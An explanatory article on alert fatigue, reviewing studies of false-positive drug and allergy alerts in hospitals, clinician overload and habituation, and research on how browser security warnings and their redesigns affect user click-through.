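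Ridgely and Greenberg suggested that medical societies endorse a national list of important drug interactions, which vendors could use with less fear of liability. They cited the Netherlands, where every hospital ordering system uses a national drug interaction database.

Hospitals add many needless warnings of their own to those from vendors. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including 15 clinicians who receive alerts and four members of the committees that approve them. One committee member said the balance leaned toward "over alerting is better than under alerting". Another said colleagues feared that not interrupting clinicians could lead to a patient safety event or a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals.

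The committees were reluctant to add new alerts but seldom changed or retired old ones, and a revision could take months. The one information systems employee in the study also judged success differently from the clinicians. This employee first asked whether an alert appeared when it was supposed to, and considered 20% acceptance very good.

The sample was small and came from one hospital, and the clinicians who volunteered may have been unusually annoyed by alerts. Khan and Schnipper first emailed about 444 clinicians, of whom four agreed to take part, and colleagues suggested the other 11. Still, the clinicians accepted false alarms for serious dangers such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, which is consistent with the rule. They also often named sepsis alerts as unhelpful, because they rarely learned anything new from them. The committees and the clinicians may therefore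 agree about how serious a danger is and still disagree about whether an alert helps.

### Alerts that ignore what the record already shows

Some false alarms occur because the software doesn't use information the hospital already has. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

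Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In another 65.8%, the new drug belonged to the same class as the recorded one. The remaining 24.5% were based on a possible cross-reaction between different classes, such as when a doctor prescribes the diuretic furosemide to a patient with a recorded allergy to Bactrim. Each such rule makes the system warn about more drugs, which adds to f.

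In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the warning. In 52%, the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. These patients could probably take the drug safely, and the evidence was in the hospital's records of drugs given, but the software checked only the allergy list.

The allergy list is often misleading. Opioids triggered more than half of the alerts, and itching was the most common recorded reaction. A clinician in the Boston interviews explained that opioids cause itching, which staff had long ago entered as an allergy, so the alert now came up with every opioid order.

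Masud and colleagues estimate that hospitals could suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy alerts. They assumed that patients who had received a drug had tolerated it, and did not check for reactions after the earlier doses. Some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in patients who previously tolerated them. The higher figure is also less reliable because it includes patients whose only earlier doses came before the allergy was recorded, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction.

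The study also leaves some doubt about why prescribers overrode the alerts. If they did so because they knew the patient tolerated the drug, they would probably have done it less often when the record showed no earlier dose. But the override rate for those alerts was 98.8%, almost the same. Some of these patients may have taken the drug at another hospital, but Masud and colleagues also consider the possibility that prescribers were overriding alerts automatically. So the software could plausibly remove half the alerts, but the logs don't show that prescribers could tell which alerts those were.

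Hospitals cannot easily turn off allergy alerts for drugs a patient has tolerated, because commercial record systems let them filter alerts only by reaction type and severity. Masud and colleagues add that hospitals worry about liability if they switch off alerts, even those that have proved ineffective.

### Alerts that reach the wrong person or come too early

An alert can also work exactly as programmed and still be useless. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined alerts in the Mayo Clinic's hospitals from January to June 2023, excluding drug interaction and allergy alerts. The hospitals had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

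The most common alert warned doctors that nobody had verified a newly admitted patient's home medications. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and clinicians overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share the job of checking the medication list, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. The warning was accurate, but the doctor could usually only wait.

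Another alert asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It used the patient's list of long-term problems instead of the reason for admission, so a patient with a history of depression could trigger it during a stay for something else. A third reminded nurses to complete blood transfusion paperwork, which they could not always do during the encounter that triggered the alert.

About half of the interruptions came from alerts related to regulation or compliance. The hospital may need to show that it gave these reminders, whether or not they change anything. If so, a better detection rule would not remove the interruptions, because the alerts exist to meet an outside requirement.

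Al Wahsh and colleagues identified "malfunctioning" alerts mainly by counting overrides, then asked a panel of more than 30 experts to explain them. Override counts alone can't show that an alert is at fault. The panel's explanations are specific enough to be credible, but the study did not check them against patients' charts.

A change in hospital policy can also turn a tolerable alert into a nuisance. In April 2023, an alert about patients who lacked the right isolation precautions for an infection became much more frequent, and it soon made up almost 10% of overrides. A technical review found no error in its logic. The Mayo Clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, which changed the precautions patients needed. The hospital had also built the alert for infection control staff and later extended it to bedside nurses, who considered the task outside their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues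 recommended sending it only to infection control staff, as a silent alert that would not interrupt anyone.

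## How people respond to false and repeated warnings

Doctors who see 11 false alarms for each warranted warning could come to ignore the software for several reasons. They may have learned that its warnings are usually wrong, they may get too many alerts in one visit to pick out the serious one, or they may have seen the same box so often that they no longer look at it. People call all of these "alert fatigue", but a hospital would need a different remedy for each.

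People who stop looking at a familiar warning box are showing *habituation*, a weakening response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. Habituation can develop even when the warnings are accurate, so it is not the same as distrust.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for ignored alerts, overload and habituation (which they called desensitization), at health centers in and around New York City. They counted false alarms as one source of overload. Distrust deserves separate treatment, though, because a person can distrust an alarm even when she has enough time to think about it.

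| Explanation | People should respond less when | The response should recover with |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | more of the alarms have turned out to be false | fewer false alarms |
| Overload | more alerts and other demands arrive together | fewer alerts per visit, or simpler work |
| Habituation | they have seen the same warning more times | a break, or a change in the warning's appearance |

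A hospital could test whether doctors ignore a warning out of distrust or habituation by changing its color and layout but not its accuracy. Doctors who had stopped noticing the warning should respond to it more often, at least for a while, but those who had learned that it was usually wrong should soon go back to dismissing it.

### Learned distrust in the laboratory

People who have experienced many false alarms become slower to respond and may ignore the alarm altogether. This learned distrust is best known as the cry-wolf effect, a term Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, credit to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz.

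Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how much less often people respond to alarms when more of them are false. They gave 138 students other tasks to work on while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% responded to nearly all or nearly none. The alarm's urgency and the main task's difficulty also changed response rates, but only modestly.

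Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they turn out to be true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, responding to a random quarter of them is the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while ignoring them all is right 75% of the time. If missing a real alarm is much worse than checking a false one, it is best to respond to all of them.

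In the earlier example, doctors saw 1,080 warnings, of which 90 were warranted. Doctors who matched the share they heeded to the share that were warranted would heed about 8%, or 90 warnings. If they chose those 90 without reading them, only seven or eight would be warranted, and the doctors would miss more than 80 dangerous orders. Their override rate would be 92%, close to what many hospitals report. Doctors who heeded exactly the 90 warranted warnings would have the same rate, so the logs can't be used to tell whether the cry-wolf effect is occurring.

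In a 2007 meta-analysis of about 20 studies of imperfect aids, Wickens and Stephen Dixon found that people performed better as the aid became more reliable. At about 70% reliability, people using an aid did no better than people without one, and below that they did worse. Wickens and Colcombe put this threshold near 75% and warned that people may keep relying on an aid that has fallen below it.

Applying this threshold directly to drug alerts would be a mistake, because reliability in such studies usually means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no warning. The software in the example correctly flags 90 dangerous orders and passes 8,910 safe ones, so it is right about 90% of 10,000 orders. That is well above the threshold, even though 92% of its warnings are false.

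### Do doctors distrust all alerts or only useless ones?

Evidence from Sanford Health, a hospital system based in South Dakota, suggests that prescribers can respond very differently to the same alert depending on the patient. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied an interruptive warning that appeared there when a doctor ordered ibuprofen, celecoxib or a similar painkiller for a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Between May 2020 and December 2024, prescribers heeded 62.6% of 2,361 alerts by removing the drug, replacing it or changing the dose.

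Doctors heeded 96.1% of alerts when the patient had never been prescribed a drug like ibuprofen, 70.8% when the last such prescription was more than 409 days old, and 25.1% when it was more recent. A doctor whose patient has taken ibuprofen for months without trouble has less to learn from the alert, so this pattern looks more like judgment than fatigue.

The pattern has other possible causes. Patients with a recent prescription may have triggered the alert before, so repetition could explain part of the gap. Massmann and colleagues also chose the 409-day cutoff after looking at the data, which probably exaggerates the contrast. The alert's default was to remove the drug, which may have raised acceptance for everyone but is unlikely to explain a difference of 71 percentage points between groups.

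Prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital made no such distinction and overrode almost 99% of allergy alerts, whether or not an earlier dose was recorded. Together, the two studies suggest that doctors keep reading alerts that are often informative and may stop reading a type that is almost always wrong. The hospitals differ in many other ways, though, and neither study randomly varied the accuracy of its alerts.

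### Overload in primary care

Ancker and colleagues' study is the most detailed test of overload in ordinary practice. It covered 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners), who received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

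No validated measure of overload existed, so the researchers built their own. They measured the amount of work by the number of patients and visits per year, and its complexity by the number of alerts per visit and the patients' recorded conditions. They couldn't judge by hand whether each of a million alerts was informative, so they counted repeats, which they defined as the same alert to the same clinician for the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

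The table compares the share of reminders that clinicians accepted, depending on whether they were above or below the median on each measure.

| Measure | Above the median | Below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Patients per year | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |

After the researchers adjusted for the other measures, each extra reminder per visit cut the likelihood of acceptance by 30%, with a confidence interval of 18% to 40%. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders cut that likelihood by 10%. The number of visits per year had no detectable effect.

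Ancker and colleagues concluded that these results were consistent with overload. However, acceptance rates can also fall if clinicians receive more reminders but accept the same number. The median clinician saw 3.2 reminders per visit. If she saw one more and accepted the same number, her acceptance rate would fall by 24%, which is within the confidence interval. She might have had no attention left for the extra reminder, or it might have been unimportant.

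Repeated reminders clearly waste clicks, but the study is weaker evidence that they make clinicians less attentive to other alerts. If clinicians ignored every repeat and treated first-time reminders as they always had, a rise in repeats from 26% to 31% of reminders would still cut the overall acceptance rate by about 7%, which is most of the 10% drop that the study found.

*A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* shows that the click rate per notice can fall even when clinicians click just as often for each patient. After a hospital system redesigned a notice, it appeared 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12, but clinicians still clicked its link 0.67 times per patient. The click rate per notice therefore fell from about 60% to about 14%.

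Other findings point to overload. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review of warfarin alerts in which only the number of simultaneous noncritical alerts was linked to inappropriate overrides. That review judged whether each override was a mistake, so a larger denominator can't explain the result. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013) tested whether health care providers remembered the content of public health messages. The odds of remembering a message were 41% lower for each extra message per week. For example, if 60% of providers remembered a message at one weekly rate, about 47% would at a rate one message higher. The trial randomly assigned providers to email, fax or text message, but not to a number of messages, so other factors associated with a higher message rate could explain part of the drop. Forgetting a message is also different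 from dismissing an alert, which the trial's recall test didn't measure.

Receiving more alerts was not always linked to ignoring more of them. In the New York data, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were almost twice as likely to accept reminders, possibly because their patients took many medicines and needed more care. Van der Sijs and colleagues' 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

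Removing alerts has also had mixed results. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts, though the drop could again come from the change in which alerts were shown. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 81% of surveyed physicians felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts and 55% admitted dismissing them unread. Removing about 13,000 noncritical alerts a month did not significantly change what physicians prescribed. This suggests that the removed alerts had done little good, but it does not show that physicians read the remaining ones more carefully.

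### Why nurse practitioners accepted more drug alerts

Clinicians in the New York clinics accepted so few drug alerts that the researchers could hardly detect any effects. The median clinician accepted 0.0% of them. Repeats seemed to lower acceptance by about as much as they did for reminders, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert for a patient once overrode later repeats 99.9% of the time.

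Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, and the gap remained after adjusting for how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, and that they may take more advice about drugs because they have less training in pharmacology. The second suggestion fits the Sanford results, since an alert is more useful to someone who doesn't already know what it says. The result calls for caution because both rates were low, there were only 19 nurse practitioners, and the confidence interval for the adjusted ratio runs from 1.7 to 12.

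### Whether clinicians tune out a repeated alert

If habituation drives overrides, clinicians should accept an alert most often when it is new and less often as the months pass. Ancker and colleagues found only six reminders that were new during the study and had enough data to follow, covering 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. The researchers thought the likely cause was that patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

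Six reminders provide only weak grounds for ruling out habituation. The clinicians were already seeing thousands of reminders a year, so a new reminder probably presented new content in a familiar format. If people habituate to the format, most of the decline could have happened before the study began. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure may have hidden such effects.

The main contrary evidence from medicine comes from a study of an alert that told doctors when a patient might qualify for a clinical trial. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians who received it over 36 weeks. The response rate fell by 2.7% with each "time period" and was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Ancker and colleagues cite this as 2.7% per week, but two trade reports, Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical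 Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* and Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, give the period as two weeks. Two weeks fits the other numbers better, because 18 successive cuts of 2.7% would bring the starting rate of about 50% down to about 31%, while 36 would bring it to about 19%.

Physicians' response rate did fall, but habituation may not be the cause. Fierce Healthcare counts 907 alerts, or about five per physician over the 36 weeks, so each physician saw little repetition. The share of alerts that led to a referral fell much faster than the response rate, from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management. Physicians may have referred their most suitable patients early, or learned that few of the others wanted to take part. In that case they would have been adjusting to how useful the alert was, as the students in Bliss and colleagues'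 study did.

Prescribers heeded the Sanford alert about as often in 2024 as in 2020, with yearly rates of 60%, 64%, 66%, 62% and 60%. This suggests that clinicians don't inevitably come to ignore an interruptive alert. But the alert appeared only about 500 times a year across a whole health system, so few doctors can have seen it often.

### Habituation to security warnings

Experiments with computer security warnings provide much better evidence of habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second viewing and kept falling with later viewings. The decline was slower for polymorphic warnings, which changed their appearance each time.

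*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) extended this work from one session to five consecutive days. Each day, 15 volunteers lay in a scanner and rated the severity of 40 security warnings, each shown four times. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest rotated among four versions, which added a symbol, a red background, a jiggling motion or a zoom. An eye tracker recorded how many times a viewer's gaze settled on each image, and the average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

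Attention partly recovered overnight, as habituation theory predicts, but not enough to offset the decline. In the brain scans, the recovery was no longer significant by the fifth day. Attention to the varied warnings fell more slowly than attention to the fixed ones, but it didn't recover any better overnight.

These measurements show where people looked and how their brains responded, but nobody in the scanner had to decide whether to heed a warning. So the researchers ran a second experiment in which 102 students used an app store on their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday the students chose, installed and ranked three apps from a list of ten. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app wanted permission to do. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their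 browsing data. They had also said that students who reviewed too many such apps could lose course credit. A quiz confirmed that the students knew the rule.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and about 37% of the warnings included a forbidden permission. At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the apps that requested one. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among students whose warnings kept changing, with 16 designs, half of them animated, shown in rotating sets of four.

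Varying the appearance slowed the decline considerably but didn't stop it. The researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, and both groups received equally accurate warnings, so distrust of the content can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them. It may explain some of the decline in both groups. The researchers had secretly checked that every app was safe, so students who broke the rule came to no harm and could have concluded that the warnings meant little.

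It is less clear how long the benefit would last beyond three weeks, since students might get used to the variations. The result also excludes 32 of the original 134 students, who did not continue beyond the first seven days. If students who disliked the changing warnings were more likely to quit, the result might overstate the benefit.

### Which explanation fits which warnings

Habituation is the best-supported explanation for why people ignore phone and computer security warnings, because when Vance and colleagues changed only the warnings' appearance, adherence changed too. People saw the warnings briefly while doing something else and already knew the rule the warnings were meant to remind them of, so their main difficulty was noticing the warnings.

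Learned distrust seems the more likely reason that prescribers ignore drug alerts, or in some cases a sound judgment that the alert contains nothing new. Prescribers who dismiss 99% of allergy alerts have seen very few that mattered, while those at Sanford kept heeding an alert that contained information that was often new to them. The evidence against habituation is much weaker, because most doctors in these studies had seen similar alerts for years before anyone measured their responses.

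This makes it risky to use the remedy for security warnings on drug alerts. New colors and animations might get a hospital's doctors to look at the alerts again, but if nine in ten were still false alarms, the doctors would spend more attention on useless warnings and learn again that they were useless. The hospital would have to make the alerts more accurate first.

The evidence on reminders for routine care favors overload as the explanation, though less firmly than the 30% figure suggests. Ancker and colleagues recommend cutting repeat reminders for the same patient. The data support that advice even if the overload explanation is wrong, because clinicians who have overridden a reminder once override its repeats 87.9% of the time.

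### What "busy" means in these studies

The studies mostly don't show that clinicians with more work dismiss more alerts. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits over a year were no less likely to accept an alert. In the Sanford data, emergency departments, where doctors are often rushed, overrode three of 75 alerts (4%), while family and internal medicine overrode 52%. The odds of an override were still 2.7 times as high in primary care as elsewhere after adjustment for whether the patient had taken such a drug before.

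*Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a 2023 trial of fluid restriction for heart failure that recruited patients through alerts to hospital doctors. The trial sent 1,191 alerts to 216 prescribers, who enrolled 23 of 145 eligible admissions. On days when doctors received a trial alert, they also received a median of 28 unrelated alerts. Doctors who gave a definite answer were no less likely to have received the alert outside normal hours than doctors who dismissed it. Resident doctors were on strike for 21 of the 153 recruitment days. One patient enrolled on those days, when about three would be expected if enrolment were evenly spread. The shortfall might reflect staffing, but the numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

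Competition for attention at the moment of the warning does seem to matter. Noncritical alerts that arrived together with a warfarin alert were associated with more mistaken overrides, and harder tasks modestly changed how Bliss and colleagues' students responded to alarms. Annual totals are a poor measure of this pressure, because a part-time clinician may see half as many patients in a year as a full-time colleague and be just as rushed with each one. Ancker and colleagues had no information about interruptions, time pressure or how many things a clinician was doing at once, so their null result is weak evidence about how a doctor responds with two minutes left and five alerts on the screen.

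## Browser security warnings: who clicks through and what redesign changed

Browser users see security warnings much less often than doctors see drug alerts. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, reports that most Chrome users in 2014 saw at most one certificate warning a month. Browser warnings are therefore a good test of whether people heed warnings they rarely see.

Researchers measure the *click-through rate*, the share of browser warnings that users continue past. The remaining share is the *adherence rate*. Like the override rate, the click-through rate does not separate careless clicks from well-judged ones.

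### Why the early laboratory results looked so bad

Two laboratory studies helped create the impression that people ignore browser warnings. Egelman and colleagues (2008) recruited 60 people for what they thought was a shopping study. The participants checked their email, which contained real shopping confirmations and fake ones from the researchers. Anyone who followed a link in a fake confirmation saw a phishing warning. The fake site fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its interruptive warning, and nobody who saw Firefox's interruptive warning.

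Sunshine and colleagues (2009) watched 100 people look up information on sites that triggered certificate warnings. On a bank's site, 90% clicked through in Internet Explorer 7 and 55% in Firefox 3. On a university library's site, everyone clicked through in Internet Explorer and 60% in Firefox.

Laboratory studies may overstate how often people ignore warnings, because participants have a task to finish and good reason to think the researchers will protect them from fraud. When another team repeated the certificate study with a more representative sample, 80% of the Firefox users clicked through, and 46% of all participants said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. A 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues also suggests that the stakes matter. Of 57 people who saw a certificate warning while logging in to a bank, 53% clicked through,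 compared with 36% of those who used their own passwords instead of playing a role with fake ones.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, reviewed older experiments on browser warnings and recommended that researchers use field methods more often to run and confirm such studies. Most of the warnings in those experiments had since changed, partly in response to their findings.

### What 25 million warnings revealed

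Akhawe, a researcher at Berkeley, and Felt, who worked at Google, used reports from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage data. The reports covered 25,405,944 warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013. The table gives the click-through rates.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may install harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
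| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of five of the six types, so the laboratory studies had overstated how often people ignore warnings. People who share usage data may be more willing than others to click through, in which case the click-through rates for all users would be even lower.

Accuracy probably explains some of the difference in click-through rates between types of warning. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a list that Google maintains, and false alarms were so rare that Akhawe and Felt treated them as negligible. Certificate warnings were much less reliable. Earlier research had found that 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered false ones because of configuration errors.

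Even an accurate warning can seem wrong. If a well-known site carried an advertisement from a dangerous source, Chrome replaced the whole page with a malware warning, while Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Chrome users may not have believed that a site they trusted was dangerous. This could explain why Chrome's malware click-through rate varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, while Firefox's hardly changed.

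Technical skill did not necessarily make people more cautious. Among Firefox users, 34.8% of those on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% of those on Windows. Linux offers no extra protection from phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggested that skilled users may feel more confident, be more curious about blocked sites or find the warnings patronizing. However, they only assumed that Linux users were more skilled, and Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users did.

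### Why the rate was 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome

The two browsers warned about the same kind of certificate problem, yet Chrome users were twice as likely to continue. Some of that gap may come from how often each browser repeated the warning.

By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to continue past a certificate warning and did not warn her again about the same certificate on that site, while Chrome warned her on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and continues past one, a click-through rate of 50%. In Chrome she makes the same choices but sees ten warnings and continues past nine, a rate of 90%.

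Akhawe and Felt did not measure how often people returned to sites with faulty certificates, but an average of about five visits to each site they continued to would explain the whole gap between Firefox's 33% and Chrome's 70%. Suppose users come across 100 such sites, leave 67 of them for good and continue to the other 33, as the Firefox rate implies. If they visit each of those 33 sites an average of 4.8 times, which is not many for a favorite site, Chrome shows them about 225 warnings and they continue past 158, or 70%.

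Chrome also refused to let users continue to some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, if the certificate was faulty. Warnings that users could not bypass made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's, and the study excluded them from its click-through rates. The Firefox rate therefore included more warnings on sites where people are likely to be careful. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers, if Chrome users would have turned back at all of the blocked sites.

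The Firefox figure is also less certain than the Chrome one. It comes from 10,976 warnings that users of a test version saw, compared with 16.7 million warnings in Chrome. It also leaves out warnings inside frames, which are parts of a page that display content from elsewhere. Including them, the rate was only 4.3%, possibly because people didn't notice the warnings in frames.

The two browsers' warnings also looked different. Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, and it took three clicks to get past, while Chrome's took one. In 2014 Felt and other Google researchers tested the effect of appearance with six experimental warnings in Chrome, which users saw 130,754 times. Felt and colleagues later reported that design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap in adherence between the browsers. When Chrome briefly used a version of Firefox's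 warning, adherence rose from about 30% to 44%. Firefox users heeded about 67% of warnings, so much of the gap remained even when the warnings looked alike.

These results make it risky to compare click-through rates across products. A browser can lower its rate by remembering exceptions or blocking the most sensitive sites, even if users are no more careful.

### How quickly people decided

Chrome also recorded how long people spent on certificate warnings. Of those who continued, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds.

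Users were quickest to dismiss the most common certificate warning in Chrome, which appeared when the browser did not trust the certificate's issuer. These warnings made up 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them, about half of the time within 1.7 seconds. Users clicked through 57.4% of the warnings about expired certificates, which made up 17.6% of the total, and took about a second longer.

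Akhawe and Felt interpreted this as a sign of warning fatigue, but users could also have been remembering an earlier decision. A site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so a Chrome user who clicked at once may have decided to proceed weeks earlier. An expired certificate usually appears on a site that worked the day before, so the warning comes as a surprise. Either way, the 24-point difference in click-through rates between the two errors suggests that at least some users noticed which warning they were looking at.

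Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. Any fact that should affect the decision therefore has to be in the warning's main text.

### A redesign that changed behavior but not understanding

Felt and colleagues set out to write a certificate warning that people would understand or, failing that, obey. They wanted users to know that the attacker is on the network between the user and the site, not at the site itself; that the data at risk is whatever the user keeps on that site; and that a false alarm is less likely on a well-run site, such as a bank's, than on a neglected one.

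The old warning in Chrome used technical terms such as "security credentials". The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and had a single sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. On a standard readability formula, the old text scored at an 11th-grade level and the new text between 6th and 7th grade.

The researchers then compared the new text with the old text and the text from three other browsers, using 7,537 responses to one-question surveys. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the error while checking email. The two choices were that the person might get malware or that a hacker might read the email, and the second was correct. With the new text, 49.2% of respondents answered correctly, up from 37.7% with the old text. Guessing would produce 50%, so the new text at best stopped misleading people.

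Respondents were no better at identifying what data was at risk. When the warning appeared to come from Bank of America's site, 18% picked bank statements, whether they saw the old or the new text. Most chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computers. With both texts, respondents did rate an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a movie site.

Design had much more influence on what people did. The new design had a bright blue button for leaving the site, while the link for continuing was plain gray text that users had to click "Advanced" to see. Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design". In June and July 2014, they randomly assigned users of Chrome's test versions to one of four warnings, and each warning appeared between 4,075 and 4,633 times.

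| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text raised adherence by 1.2 points, and the new design with a gray background raised it by another 26. The experiment did not test the old text with the new design, so the simpler wording may have helped once the buttons had changed. The button for continuing was also slightly larger with the new text, which may have hidden a small benefit from the wording.

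Google released the gray version in August 2014. Adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% in the previous month to 62%, and it was still 61% four months later, around the turn of the year. Each figure is based on more than 20 million warnings. The before-and-after comparison is not randomized, but its result agrees with the experiment's. By contrast, students' adherence in the phone experiment on habituation dropped sharply within three weeks, but they saw several warnings a day.

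It is less clear which part of the redesign caused the improvement. Akhawe and Felt had doubted that extra clicks deterred people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. In Firefox, 84% of people who made the first two clicks past a certificate warning also made the third. Felt and colleagues, drawing partly on the 2014 experiment, estimated the benefit of extra clicks at between 2% and 15%, depending on the step. That is too little to explain the whole improvement, so the contrast between the blue button and the gray link probably mattered too.

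### Why obedience without understanding matters

Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they do not know whether the redesign helped most in those cases. If 10 of every 1,000 certificate warnings were warranted and users couldn't tell which, then at the old warning's 37% adherence they would escape about four of the ten attacks and abandon 366 harmless sites. At the redesign's 62%, they would escape about six attacks and abandon 614 harmless sites. Per 1,000 warnings, the redesign would protect two or three more people and lead about 250 more to leave a safe site.

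Someone who understood that the danger comes from the network might turn back when the warning appears on airport wifi but continue at home to a local club's neglected website, where they have no private data. The surveys offer little evidence that many people reason this way. In an earlier survey by Sunshine and colleagues, some respondents thought that certificate warnings were about viruses, and one felt safe because they used a Mac.

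A bright button also favors whatever choice the designer prefers. That is fairly safe when the designer knows much more about the danger than the user does, as with certificate warnings. It would be riskier on a drug alert, where the doctor may have information about the patient that the software lacks, and the button could steer her away from a drug the patient needs.

Some of the extra adherence may not reflect agreement with the warning. A few of Sunshine's participants asked to switch browsers because they couldn't work out how to get past Firefox's warning. Felt and colleagues monitored Chrome's help pages for complaints from people who couldn't find the hidden link and found none, but they couldn't count users who gave up or opened another browser.

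There is still a reasonable case for steering people. Users made half of their decisions about certificate warnings within about two seconds, and none of the text the researchers tried taught them much. Some security specialists also want users to turn back from false alarms, because losing visitors gives a site's owner a reason to fix the certificate. On this view, a warning can do good even if the person who sees it learns nothing, although that person is still inconvenienced.

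Asking people why they continued might reveal which misunderstandings matter. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users when they encountered real warnings. Users gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning, depending on the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, was dominant. If that pattern holds, further gains will probably have to come from correcting many small misunderstandings, which is harder than changing a button's color.

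### Chrome's warning about unencrypted sites

A certificate warning appears when a site tries and fails to set up a secure connection over HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP. Sites that use plain HTTP don't try, so anyone who controls part of the network can read what a user sends to them or replace the page with a malicious one.

For years Chrome marked HTTP pages with a passive "Not secure" label beside the address. According to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), Google considered this inadequate because people may overlook the label, and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. They never see it if an HTTP page immediately redirects them to an encrypted one. In one laboratory eye-tracking study that Akhawe and Felt describe, none of 16 people looked at the browser's passive security indicators during ordinary browsing.

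Thompson, Acer and colleagues announced in *HTTPS by default* (October 2025) that Chrome would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Users had been able to turn on such a warning since 2022. Google planned to make it the default in April 2026 for more than a billion users who had chosen a higher level of protection, and for everyone else in October 2026 with version 154.

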